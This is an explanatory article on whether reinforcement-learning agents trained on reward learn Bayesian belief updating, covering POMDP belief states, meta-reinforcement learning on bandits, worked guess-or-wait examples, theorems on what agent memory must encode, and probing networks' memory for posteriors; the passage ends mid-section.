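# Bayesian belief updating in trained agents: sequential decisions, information-seeking and unseen parameters

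## Hidden states, noisy observations and Bayesian updating

Bayesian belief updating means revising probabilities in response to evidence using Bayes' rule, which makes the new probability of a hypothesis proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. An agent that has only noisy or partial observations of its surroundings does best if it keeps a probability for each possible state of those surroundings, updates these probabilities after every observation, and uses them to choose its actions. Engineers can program an agent to do this, but in reinforcement learning the agent, usually a neural network, learns by trial and error from a single number, the reward, which does not specify how to update probabilities. Whether agents trained this way still learn to follow Bayes' rule is an empirical question that a good score on a task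 is not enough to answer.

An agent that is too confident in a few unreliable readings commits to a decision too early, and one that is not confident enough keeps gathering observations it does not need.

### Acting on incomplete observations

The standard model of these problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, took it over from operations research and introduced it with a robot that has to find its way around a large office building. The robot has a map. Its movements sometimes fail or overshoot, though, and its sensors sometimes take a corridor for a corner, so it never knows for certain where on the map it is. A POMDP consists of:

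- a set S of states that the environment can be in, and a set A of actions;
- a transition function T(s'|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s';
- a reward function R(s,a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
- a set Ω of observations, and an observation function O(o|s',a), the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s'.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent sees only the observation o, never the state s, so s is called the hidden state. The agent aims to maximize its expected total reward, often discounting later rewards.

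A policy that reacts only to the latest observation would make the robot do the same thing in every place that looks alike. Nor is it enough to work out the single most probable location and act as if the robot were there. The robot may be almost certain that it stands in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and in that position the sensible course may be to read a sign on the wall. To choose well, it needs its degree of uncertainty as well as its best guess. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore have the agent keep a belief state b, which assigns a probability b(s) to every state s. After action a and observation o, the agent replaces b by a new belief state b':

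b'(s') ∝ O(o|s',a) Σ_s T(s'|s,a) b(s)

This procedure is called the Bayes filter. The sum predicts how probable each state s' is by adding the probabilities of reaching it from every possible previous state, each weighted by how probable that previous state was. The factor in front then corrects the prediction, raising the probability of states that make the actual observation likely and lowering the rest. The sign ∝ ("is proportional to") means that the agent then divides every result by the same number so that the probabilities sum to 1.

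Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate Bayesian updating with a corridor of four squares in a row, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. The actions "east" and "west" work with probability 0.9 and otherwise move the agent the opposite way, except that an agent moving into a wall stays put. At the start, the agent is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east, and the prediction step gives squares 1 to 4 the probabilities 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then does not see the goal, which rules out square 3, and dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum gives 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. A second move east, again without seeing the goal, gives 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent has learned a good deal about its location, even though each observation alone looks the same in squares 1, 2 and 4.

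### Why the belief state is enough

A statistic is anything one can compute from the history of actions and observations. It is sufficient if it keeps everything the agent needs for prediction or choice, and minimal if it also keeps nothing else. The full history is trivially sufficient, but it grows without limit. The belief state is also sufficient. Because the process is Markov, the future depends on the past only through the present hidden state, so the probabilities of the present states determine the chance of any future observation or reward under any plan. The agent can compute its next belief state from the current one, the new action and the new observation, without using the earlier history. If two histories end in the same belief state, the agent should behave the same way after both.

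This turns the POMDP into an ordinary decision problem in which the "state" is b itself and the reward for an action is its average over the states, Σ_s b(s)R(s,a). Kaelbling and colleagues remark that such a reward looks odd, since the agent appears to earn it merely for believing that it is in a good state. They reply that the belief state comes from a correct model of the environment, so its probabilities are the true frequencies with which the agent occupies each state. If T or O is wrong, the same calculation still produces probabilities and average rewards, but they need not match the true ones.

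*The Bayesian Agent* (royf, 2012), a plain-language post on the forum LessWrong, describes the belief state as a minimal sufficient statistic of the observable history. This is right for an agent that needs the whole hidden state. If part of the hidden state never affects reward, an agent can drop its probabilities for that part without performing worse, so there is no obvious reason to expect a network trained only for reward to keep them.

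Computing the exact belief state and the best policy is rarely feasible, and Murphy (2024) calls it "wildly intractable" in general in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview. Designers usually give the agent its last few observations instead, or give it a learned memory, hoping that the memory will come to serve the same function as the belief state.

### Unknown parameters as hidden states that stay fixed

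The office robot knows its own error rates, but agents often don't. An agent may not know how noisy its sensor is, or how often a slot machine pays out. Such numbers are called parameters, and they fix how the environment behaves throughout an episode. Learning them may seem like a different sort of task from working out a location.

Formally it is the same task. Let θ stand for the unknown parameters and treat the pair (s,θ) as the hidden state. The s part moves as before, while θ keeps its value until the episode ends. The filter then reads

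b'(s',θ) ∝ O_θ(o|s',a) Σ_s T_θ(s'|s,a) b(s,θ)

and a single update revises the probabilities of locations and of noise levels together. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives this recipe for problems whose transition probabilities are partly unknown: add the unknown parameters to the state, and the result is a POMDP. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) carries it through to the case where the state is hidden and the agent must also learn both T and O. Murphy's everyday instance is a video game that generates a fresh level for each episode.

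The only real difference is that θ stays fixed. Uncertainty about a location can grow again as the agent moves, whereas evidence about a fixed parameter only accumulates. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, where the only hidden quantities are parameters. The agent repeatedly picks one of several arms, each of which pays out at its own unknown rate. If all rates between 0 and 1 are equally probable initially, then after three payouts and one failure an arm's expected rate is (3+1)/(4+2), or two thirds. The belief state then consists of two counts for each arm, its payouts and its failures. An untried arm has an expected rate of one half, but it may still be worth pulling because the result gives information about its rate.

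An agent that weighs such lessons correctly, and so has the highest expected return, is Bayes-optimal. Bayes-optimality is always relative to a prior, the probabilities from which the agent starts. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) describes the solution as the best course of action for a Bayesian agent with that prior, and a different prior may call for different actions on the same evidence. In a comment under the LessWrong post, royf illustrates the designer's role with a rover bound for Mars. The engineers know the planet's gravity and can build it in. They don't know the wind at the landing site, so the rover has to measure it, but they do have expectations about how strong it may be and how fast it may change, and those expectations affect what the rover can learn.

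### Networks with memory, and how to train them to adapt

A neural network computes its output from its input using many adjustable numbers called weights. The simplest networks have no memory, so the same input always produces the same output. A recurrent network has a memory state, which is a list of internal activations carried over from the previous step. At each step, it combines this list with the new observation to produce an action and a new list. The list has a fixed length however long the episode lasts. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps the activations computed from earlier inputs, so its memory grows with the history. At each step, it computes how much each of these activations should influence its output, an operation called attention.

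Murphy writes the agent's update as z_{t+1} = SU(z_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), where the new internal state is computed from the old internal state, the action and the new observation. Both the Bayes filter and a recurrent network have this form, but it doesn't constrain what the network's activations represent. Tan and Xu (2026), in *From POMDP Theory to Deep RL with Particle Filters*, observe that recurrent agents can do well under partial observability while their memory states remain hard to interpret as beliefs. A transformer has access to the whole history, so it may never condense that history into probabilities.

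Such a network learns to adapt within an episode if it repeatedly meets new parameters during training. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) and *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) presented this idea in the same month and use roughly the same procedure. The researchers draw an environment, such as a bandit with new payout rates, at random from a fixed distribution and clear the network's memory state. The network then interacts with that environment for a set number of steps. Its input at each step includes its previous action and the resulting reward, so its memory can store the consequences of its choices. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise total reward over all the steps, and the cycle repeats with a new environment. After training, the researchers freeze the weights, so the network can learn about a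 new environment only through its activations. The subtitle of *RL²*, *Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning*, refers to the fast learning in the activations and the slow learning in the weights. This approach is called memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, and the distribution of environments is called the training prior.

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off between exploring and exploiting as implicit in the objective. There is no separate reward for exploration, but a network that must maximise reward over the whole period benefits from learning early what sort of environment it is in. Murphy notes that recurrent policies do not usually plan to gather information because they do not explicitly represent uncertainty, though such behaviour can arise through meta-learning.

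The method works well on bandits. With five arms and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network collected 78.7 payouts on average, compared with 49.9 for random choice and 78.3 for an approximation to the Gittins index, a rule that is Bayes-optimal when the game goes on indefinitely and later rewards are discounted. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network fell behind the approximation, averaging 438.9 payouts to its 463.7. The researchers then trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins rule directly, and it matched the rule's performance, so the shortfall was due to learning from reward and not to a lack of capacity in the network. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from their network's inputs in their own bandit experiments, performance dropped to chance, so the adaptation depended on memory of past rewards.

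### A worked example: guess or wait

*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Xiao, 2026) uses a small game with both a hidden state and a hidden parameter (RWKV is a kind of recurrent network). The hidden state is a sign z, set to +1 or −1 with equal probability at the start of each episode. Each observation x is z plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The hidden parameter is σ, which is drawn from the range 0.3 to 1.2 for each episode and not shown to the agent. After each observation, the agent can wait for another, for a reward of −0.05, or guess the sign, for a reward of +1 if the guess is right and −1 if it is wrong. Sequences are ten steps long.

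Suppose first that the agent knows σ. The evidence in one observation is the logarithm of how much more probable that observation is under z = +1 than under z = −1. For Gaussian noise this is

[(x+1)² − (x−1)²] / 2σ² = 2x/σ²

Evidence from independent observations adds up, so the log-odds after several observations are 2/σ² times the sum of the observations. The function 1/(1+e^(−L)) turns log-odds L back into a probability. Neuroscientists use the same model for judgements about noisy motion on a screen. Lecture notes from the Drugowitsch Lab present it with the same two signs and noise.

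Suppose the observations are 0.8 and then 0.3, with σ = 1. The first gives log-odds of 1.6, or an 83% probability that z is +1. The second adds 0.6, which brings the log-odds to 2.2 and the probability to 90%. If σ is 1.5, the same two readings give log-odds of only 2.2/2.25, or 0.98, and a probability of about 73%. An agent that assumed σ was 1 when it was 1.5 would therefore be much too confident, putting the probability at 90% instead of about 73%.

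In a simple case where σ is also hidden, it is either 1 or 1.5 with equal probability. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of the readings under each of the four combinations of z and σ, then normalising, gives 61% for σ = 1 and 83% for z = +1. The 83% is the average of 90% and 73%, weighted by the updated probabilities of the two noise levels. The readings 2.6 and −1.5 also sum to 1.1, so an agent that knew σ would end with the same 90% or 73% as before. But readings so far apart are more likely under heavy noise, so the probability of σ = 1 is 14% instead of 61%, and that of z = +1 is 75% instead of 83%.

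If the noise level is known, the agent only needs to keep the sum of the readings. If it is hidden, the agent also needs the number of readings and the sum of their squares, because it infers σ from their spread. A common shortcut is to choose the most likely parameter value and filter only the hidden state; Tan and Xu's algorithm does this, re-estimating the parameters at intervals. On the readings 0.8 and 0.3, the shortcut would select σ = 1 and report 90%, while the full calculation gives 83%. The difference shrinks as evidence about σ builds up. *Optimal decision-making with time-varying evidence reliability* treats the idealised case of a continuous stream of evidence, where the difference vanishes because the agent can determine the stream's reliability at once, which it can't do from ten separate readings.

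If the agent guesses now, its expected payoff is the probability of being right minus the probability of being wrong. If it waits once and then guesses, it loses 0.05 in exchange for the chance that the next reading will correct a mistake. After readings of 0.8 and 0.3, only a reading below −1.1 would reverse the guess, and one can calculate how often that happens and how often the reversal would be right. The payoffs below exclude the penalties for earlier waiting.

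| Noise level σ | Probability of z = +1 | Guess now | Wait once, then guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, known | over 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1, known | 90% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 1.5, known | 73% | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 1 or 1.5, hidden | 83% | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Another observation is not worth its cost at σ = 0.5, barely worth it at σ = 1, and clearly worth it at σ = 1.5. The value of information for one further observation is the expected gain before subtracting the cost, about 0.06 at σ = 1 and 0.14 at σ = 1.5. Waiting can be worth more than this because the agent may wait again afterwards.

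*Time-varying decision boundaries*, a study of when to stop sampling, separates two problems in a task like this, how much to sample and which alternative to choose. In the guessing game, σ affects only how much to sample, because the better guess is the sign of the sum at any noise level. An agent that doesn't know σ could therefore make the better guess every time it stops and still lose reward by stopping at the wrong times.

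### Four questions about a trained agent

That gap between correct choices and well-calibrated confidence is one example of a wider problem. Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, report that meta-trained agents can come close to Bayes-optimal behaviour yet often fail to learn the compact belief state that would produce it. Claims that an agent "is Bayesian" combine four questions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

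One can judge how well the agent acts by comparing its reward with that of the Bayes-optimal agent. A high score may show little if the task is easy. When σ is 0.3, the sign of the first reading is wrong in fewer than one in a thousand episodes, so a network with no memory would score nearly as well as the Bayes-optimal agent.

Testing whether an agent's memory state holds the posterior, the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns given everything observed so far, can be misleading. A transformer with all the readings in its context has the information needed to compute the posterior, whether or not it has ever done so. A list of the readings in a notebook contains the same information.

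An agent's confidence might be about right on average and still shift too far on the latest reading, which would differ from updating by Bayes' rule. Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 90% after readings of 0.8 and 0.3 in either order, but a network that favours recent evidence would give a different posterior for each order.

A network may track the posterior accurately without acting on it. For example, it might hold an accurate posterior of 90% in one episode and 73% in another, but guess after the second reading in both because guessing after two readings brought enough reward in training.

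## The argument that training on reward produces Bayesian updating

Nobody programs Bayes' rule into these networks, but there is a theoretical reason to expect them to follow it. Ortega and colleagues set it out in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), first for networks that predict a sequence and then for networks that act. For an agent trained by memory-based meta-reinforcement learning, the argument has four premises:

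1. Every training episode draws its parameters from a fixed distribution.
2. The average return in training therefore equals the expected return under that distribution, and the policy that maximises it is Bayes-optimal with that distribution as its prior.
3. The network can represent this policy, and training finds it.
4. The policy responds differently to histories that call for different actions, so the network's memory has to tell those histories apart.

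If all four premises hold, the memory state must contain whatever the posterior implies about which action to take. Researchers make the first premise true when they write the program that generates the episodes, and the second is a mathematical result.

### Where Bayes' rule enters

Take a bandit with two arms. Before each episode of n pulls, the training program draws the payout rates θ₁ and θ₂ independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The policy π gives the probability of each action after each history of pulls and results. Averaged over many episodes, the return is

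J(π) = ∫ p(θ) E[r₁ + … + r_n | θ, π] dθ

where p(θ) is the density of the training distribution and r_t is 1 if pull t pays out and 0 if it fails. Now sort the training episodes by history. Let h be a history in which arm 1 has paid out s₁ times and failed f₁ times, and arm 2 has paid out s₂ times and failed f₂ times. Its probability is

P(h|θ,π) = C(h) · θ₁^s₁ (1−θ₁)^f₁ · θ₂^s₂ (1−θ₂)^f₂

C(h) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gave to its own choices along the way. The agent can't see θ, so C(h) is the same for every θ. Among all the training episodes that contain h, the payout rates therefore have a density proportional to p(θ) times the four powers, which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives. In other words, the posterior is a frequency in the training data: how often each pair of payout rates lies behind the history that the network has just seen. In those episodes,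 the next pull of arm i pays out a fraction

m_i = (s_i + 1)/(s_i + f_i + 2)

of the time. One can then find the best policy by working backwards from the last pull. With k pulls left, the highest expected number of further payouts is

V_k = max_i { m_i [1 + V_{k−1}(after a payout on arm i)] + (1 − m_i) V_{k−1}(after a failure on arm i) }

with V₀ = 0. Apart from the number of pulls left, the formula depends only on the four counts.

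Suppose that arm 1 has paid out five times in nine pulls, arm 2 is untried, and two pulls remain. The expected rates are 6/11, or 55%, for arm 1 and 50% for arm 2. Pulling arm 1 and then choosing the better arm gives 1.091 expected payouts. Pulling arm 2 first gives 1.106, because a payout there would raise its expected rate to 67% in time for the last pull. With only one pull left, arm 1 is the better choice. A network that maximises average return must therefore pull the arm with the lower expected rate when two pulls remain, but not when only one does.

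The same reasoning works for any POMDP if one replaces the powers of θ with the transition and observation probabilities. But it determines the policy's behaviour only after histories that the policy produces during training. Changing the response to a history that never occurs does not change J(π), so the argument gives no basis for predicting what a network will do when a parameter value outside the training prior leads to unfamiliar histories.

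### Whether training finds the optimum

The less doubtful half of the third premise is that the agent can represent the Bayes-optimal policy. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a recurrent network can in principle encode the belief state in its memory, but in practice may struggle when exploration takes many steps and looks very different from the behaviour that later earns reward. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that a network trained with RL² behaves like the Bayes-optimal policy if training has converged to its optimum.

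*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports that Bayes-optimal agents are fixed points of meta-training, meaning that further training doesn't change them. A network that starts from random weights may still settle on a strategy that isn't Bayes-optimal, as Duan and colleagues' network did on a bandit problem with 50 arms.

A clearer example comes from *Learning Not to Learn* (2020), which used two-armed bandits in which one arm is deterministic. Depending on the length of the episode and the amount of uncertainty, the Bayes-optimal policy is either to explore the other arm and learn from the results or to always take the deterministic arm. Trained networks behaved much as the theory predicts, but near the boundary between these two regimes, some explored and learned while the rest never explored. One would expect this split if the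 training objective had two local maxima and chance determined which one a network reached. *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) likewise reports that RL² and some of its successors can converge to never exploring when good exploration requires giving up early reward.

Results are worse outside bandit tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* reports that the performance of RL² on simulated locomotion and robot-manipulation tasks rises slightly at the start of training and then hardly improves. That counts against the premise that training finds the optimum, but we can't tell from a low score whether the network failed to update its beliefs or failed to control a body.

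Fellows, Kaplowitz and colleagues (2024) prove in *Bayesian Exploration Networks* that existing "model-free" Bayesian methods can fall arbitrarily far short of the Bayes-optimal policy. By model-free they mean methods that keep a probability distribution over the long-run value of actions instead of over how the environment works. Some of these methods use the current posterior for all future steps, so they ignore what the agent will learn. Others take the policies that would be best if the agent knew its environment and mix them according to the posterior.

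The tiger problem is the counterexample for the mixing methods. In this standard POMDP, a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent can listen, at a small loss of reward, before opening one. An agent that knew where the tiger was would never listen, so no mixture of such policies ever listens. Similarly, in the game of guessing a sign from noisy readings, an agent that knew the sign would never wait for another reading, so a mixing method would never wait either, even when waiting would raise its expected reward.

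This proof does not cover memory-based meta-reinforcement learning. A network trained with RL² chooses its actions from the whole history and learns from the total return, so nothing in its design prevents it from responding to what it observes. Fellows and colleagues discuss RL² alongside the model-based methods and object to it on practical grounds. They note that exact solutions are usually intractable and that the designer must be able to sample environments from a known distribution, which is usually impossible for real-world settings. The argument that training on reward produces Bayesian updating assumes such a distribution, so it holds for a simulator but supports much weaker conclusions about an agent whose training environments differ from the ones it will meet.

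The experiment by Fellows and colleagues bears on whether training finds the optimum. In a seven-by-seven grid, an agent had to rescue four victims and avoid eight hazards, and could listen for clues to their locations. A recurrent network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, did worse than a mixing method, which itself never learned to listen properly. Fellows and colleagues' network solved the task, but their guarantee that it becomes Bayes-optimal also applies only in the limit of complete optimisation.

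### What the memory has to keep

Suppose training reaches the optimum. The network's action depends on its memory state and current input, so two histories with different optimal actions after the same input must leave the memory in different states. The network can use the same memory state for histories that have the same optimal actions from then on.

How much this demands depends on the task. In an episode of two or three pulls of the two-armed bandit, the Bayes-optimal policy is to stay with an arm that has just paid out and switch after a failure, so the network needs to remember only its last action and whether it paid out. In an episode of four pulls, this rule chooses the wrong arm after two kinds of history. After two payouts and then a failure on the same arm, it switches from an arm with an expected payout rate of 60% to an untried one at 50%. After a failure on one arm, then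 a payout and a failure on the other, it switches from an arm at 50% to one at 33%. Each history occurs in one episode out of twelve. The rule collects 2.256 payouts on average, compared with 2.278 for the Bayes-optimal policy and 2 for random choice.

The rule therefore gets about 99% of the best possible reward without counting anything. The difference of 0.022 payouts per episode is also small compared with the effect of chance, which can easily change the total by a whole payout, so training gives the network only a weak signal to replace the rule with counts. A network trained on a task like this could get an excellent score while encoding very little of the posterior.

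In longer episodes the agent's memory has to hold more information, because histories that require the same action now may require different actions later. Suppose that an episode has eleven pulls and the first eight all went to arm 1. Whether arm 1 has paid out five times or seven, the best choice for the ninth pull is arm 1. If that pull fails, the agent should switch to the untried arm if arm 1 had paid out five times, but stay with arm 1 if it had paid out seven times. The agent's memory therefore has to distinguish the two records before the ninth pull fails.

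This sets a minimum on what the memory must distinguish, but no maximum. For example, the reward does not penalize a network for also storing the order of the payouts. The argument therefore shows neither that the memory state holds the full posterior nor that it is a minimal summary.

### When the same place calls for opposite actions

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, turn the fourth premise into a theorem. They consider an agent that sees everything about its situation except for one fixed feature of the environment, which they call the domain. The agent also has a goal, which it can see. The theorem makes these assumptions about a pair of domains:

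- for some goal, every nearly optimal policy passes through the same "bottleneck" state in both domains, with probability at least ρ and within T steps;
- the good actions at the bottleneck in one domain do not overlap with those in the other, and in each domain they are better than every alternative by at least ε_gap;
- a single policy comes within ε_opt of the best possible return for every goal in every domain.

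The agent discounts reward by a factor γ at each step. If ε_opt is less than ½ργ^T ε_gap, the agent's memory states at the bottleneck must have different distributions in the two domains. This follows because a nearly optimal agent must usually take a good action in each domain, the good actions differ, and the agent's action depends only on its memory and its goal. The theorem also gives a lower bound on the distance between the distributions, and this bound rises towards complete separation as ε_opt approaches zero. The theorem does not assume that the agent uses Bayes' rule or has any explicit representation of the domain.

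The researchers tested the idea in ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork with one arm going up and one down. The goal is at the end of one arm. In one domain the actions "up" and "down" work normally, and in the other they are swapped. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent can't tell which domain it is in while it is in the corridor, but a single step into either arm reveals it, and the agent can then turn back if it has gone the wrong way.

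They trained each type of network eight times, for 5,000 episodes. They then fitted a simple classifier to predict the domain from the network's activations at the fork. On the first visit, the classifier's accuracy was 0.48 for every network tested, which is chance level. The table gives its accuracy on later visits.

| Network | Success rate | Domain predicted correctly on later visits |
|---|---|---|
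| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Last three observations and two actions | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, given observations | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Recurrent, given observations and its own actions | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| No memory, told the domain | 1.00 | not reported |
| Recurrent, told the domain | 0.78 | not reported |

The classifier results fit the prediction well, but ForkWorld is a weak test of Bayesian updating. Because movement in the grid is deterministic, one step into an arm raises the probability of the true domain from 50% to 100%, with no intermediate values. A network only needs to record which way it moved.

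The network without memory succeeded in only 19% of episodes, although always picking the same action at the fork would have succeeded in half. Yamin and colleagues attribute this to conflicting training signals that kept the network from settling on either action. The recurrent network that was told the domain succeeded no more often than the one that had to infer it. Since the first network was told the domain, its failures must come from training.

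The theorem also does not apply to agents that have to discover the domain for themselves, as those in the experiment do. It takes the best possible return in a domain to be that of an agent that knows the domain, and it covers only agents that fall short of this by less than about 0.01 in both domains. An agent that reaches the fork for the first time without knowing the domain has to guess, and with ForkWorld's step cost and discount factor of 0.99 it loses about 0.02 in at least one of the two. The separation that the classifier found on later visits is consistent with the reasoning behind the theorem but is not an instance of it, since an agent that knew the domain would walk straight through the fork and never return.

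Yamin and colleagues prove a second theorem about how much of the environment can be reconstruted from the agent's memory. If the memory is enough to predict the value of each action for a large family of extra goals, each of which tests what one action does next, then a separate model can recover the effects of actions from it. The proof depends mainly on the extra goals, because a memory that is enough to predict values for all of them must already contain predictions about the next step. The agents in ForkWorld did not train on such goals. Even so, a model fitted to the memory of the recurrent network that received only observations predicted the next position at the fork with an error rate of 17%, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common position.

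*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) compares an agent's bets with the best bets anyone could make from the same history, rather than with those of an agent that already knows its environment. Each bet is on whether some event will follow a given sequence of actions. If the event has a probability of 80% after one history and 20% after another, an agent with the same memory state after both must bet, or randomise, in the same way each time. It wins half of its bets on average instead of 80%, which is a relative loss of 37.5%. If one probability is at least g above 50% and the other at least g below, the relative loss on the pair is at least 2g/(1+2g). An agent with a low average loss therefore can't often have the same memory state after histories that call for opposite, confident bets. This holds even if the agent isn't close to optimal in every environment.

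Nayebi also proves that such bets leave much of the posterior undetermined. A perfect bettor backs the likelier outcome whether its probability is 60% or 95%, so one can't infer the exact probability from the bets alone. One can estimate it by making the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with different known chances of winning. With ten evenly spaced lotteries and perfect choices, the estimate is accurate to within about five percentage points on average. The choice between guessing and waiting in the sign-guessing game similarly depends on how confident the agent is as well as on which sign it favours. By varying the stakes, a designer can make reward depend on more of the posterior.

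The argument also depends on how a task's goals are stated. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends an earlier proof that capable agents must contain a model of their environment, but the goals it uses refer directly to the hidden states. Without such goals, an optimal agent may not need a model of the underlying environment at all, for example when it can observe nothing.

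### Whether the result is surprising

Some researchers think the appearance of learning inside trained networks is too obvious to need a special explanation. The debate took place under *matt botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a LessWrong post about an interview with Matt Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research. Botvinick said his group trained a recurrent network by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks and found, apparently to their surprise, that the network had acquired its own learning algorithm. According to the post, the group concluded that this would happen if the system has a memory, a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains its weights, and the training tasks resemble each other.

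The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that this was "extremely basic RL theory". An agent in a bandit problem doesn't know which arm is best, so it has to find out from the results. POMDP theory already implies that a good policy under partial observability depends on the history, and a policy that uses the history well will look like learning. The moderator who had selected the post for wider attention partly withdrew the endorsement after reading this.

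Shah's reply is correct about why the networks adapt, and it uses the same reasoning as the first two premises. It also relies on the third premise, because POMDP theory describes the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training will find it. In *Learning Not to Learn*, no one could have predicted from theory alone which networks near the boundary would explore.

The theory also does not specify how a network adapts. Another commenter suggested that the network might follow a simple rule, such as usually picking the image that had brought the most reward over the last ten steps and otherwise picking at random. A third replied that the researchers were making the stronger claim that the network's internal dynamics learn the sufficient statistics of the Bayes-optimal solution. Shah's argument is compatible with both accounts, since both policies depend on the history. High reward is also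 weak evidence for one account over the other, because the stay-or-switch rule comes so close to the optimum with four pulls. Distinguishing them requires examining the memory state, or the network's choices after the few histories on which the two policies disagree, such as two payouts and then a failure.

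## Reading the posterior from a network's memory

A researcher can test whether a trained network keeps the posterior by trying to predict it from the network's memory state. The posterior is decodable to the extent that the prediction is accurate on new histories. The two usual measures are the error of a probe, which is a model fitted to make this prediction, and the mutual information between the memory state and the posterior.

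### Two measures of decodability

The researcher runs the network through many episodes and records its memory state h at each step, together with the true posterior b for the same history, which the network never receives. If the environment has a finite number of states and the researcher knows the transition and observation probabilities, the Bayes filter gives b exactly. If the states are continuous, the sums in the filter become integrals that usually have no exact solution, so the researcher instead uses a particle filter, which approximates the posterior with a large set of guessed states, or particles. At each step, the filter moves every particle at random according to the transition probabilities, weights it by the probability of the new observation, and redraws the set so that heavily weighted particles appear more often.

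A linear probe predicts the posterior as b̂ = Wh + c. The researcher chooses the matrix W and the vector c to minimise the squared error on some of the recorded pairs, then computes

R² = 1 − Σ|b − b̂|² / Σ|b − b̄|²

on the rest, where b̄ is the average posterior. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 means that the probe does no better than always answering b̄.

Mutual information measures how much the memory state reduces uncertainty about the posterior:

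I(h;b) = Σ p(h,b) log₂ [ p(h,b) / (p(h) p(b)) ]

The mutual information between h and b is zero if they are independent, and it can't exceed the entropy of b, which is the average number of bits needed to specify the posterior. Re-encoding either variable with a smooth, invertible function doesn't change it, as Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst note in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents* (2022). It measures all the information h carries about the posterior, including any that a linear probe may miss because the network stores it in a convoluted form.

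A memory state may consist of dozens of numbers, so tabulating p(h,b) is impractical. Researchers instead train a second network T to give high scores to real pairs of h and b and low scores to pairs with shuffled posteriors. The average score of the real pairs, minus the logarithm of the average of e^T over the shuffled pairs, is a lower bound on the mutual information. Training T to raise this bound brings it closer to the true value.

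### Networks that learn the value of actions

In the journal version of their work, *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (2022), Lambrechts and colleagues tracked mutual information during recurrent Q-learning, in which a network learns to predict the return from each possible action after each history if the best choices are made from then on. They trained five kinds of recurrent network, four times each.

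One task was the T-Maze, a corridor with a junction at the far end. The agent's first observation shows whether the treasure lies up or down from the junction, and after that every square of the corridor looks the same. The treasure is worth 4, and bumping into a wall costs 0.1. In another task, Mountain Hike, the agent crosses hilly ground and observes only a noisy measurement of its altitude. A harder version of the T-Maze added random movements, and in a harder version of Mountain Hike the agent starts facing an unknown direction.

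Mutual information and return rose together in all the tasks. Their linear correlation across networks and stages of training ranged from 0.53 to 0.82, depending on the task. In a maze with a corridor of length 50, the agent can be in 51 positions under either of two layouts, so the entropy of the posterior is at most log₂ 102, or 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information. With a corridor of length 100, they reached about 7.0 bits out of a possible 7.66.

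No network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return in either maze, even though a single bit is enough to act perfectly. The agent only has to walk right until it sees the junction and then turn the correct way. The likely explanation is that the networks were trained to predict values. Rewards shrink by a factor of 0.98 per step, so the value of the best action rises from 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction, and a network can't predict these values without tracking its position. Lambrechts and colleagues say that predicting values generally takes a richer summary of the history than acting does, but they still expect similar results for networks that learn a policy directly. The T-Maze gives some reason to doubt this, because such a network wouldn't need to track its position.

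Mutual information could rise during training even if the memory got no better at tracking the posterior. An agent that stays near the start visits few states, so its posterior has low entropy and the mutual information can't be high. As the agent gets better at the task, it visits more of the maze, and this alone could raise the measure. However, the researchers also fed the networks histories produced by entirely random actions, whose distribution stays the same throughout training, and mutual information still rose. They ran this experiment on only one kind of network, but it is good evidence that training changed the memory itself.

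### Networks that only predict reward

Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning*, trained networks to predict a single number, the expected discounted future reward. The networks took no actions. The tasks came from experiments in which mice smelled an odour and received a drop of liquid between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version, 10% of trials had no reward.

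In that version, the posterior probability that a reward is coming is 90% just after the odour. It falls to about 79% after two seconds without a reward, and to zero after 2.8 seconds. The full posterior covers 25 states because it also tracks the time since the last event, in steps of 200 milliseconds.

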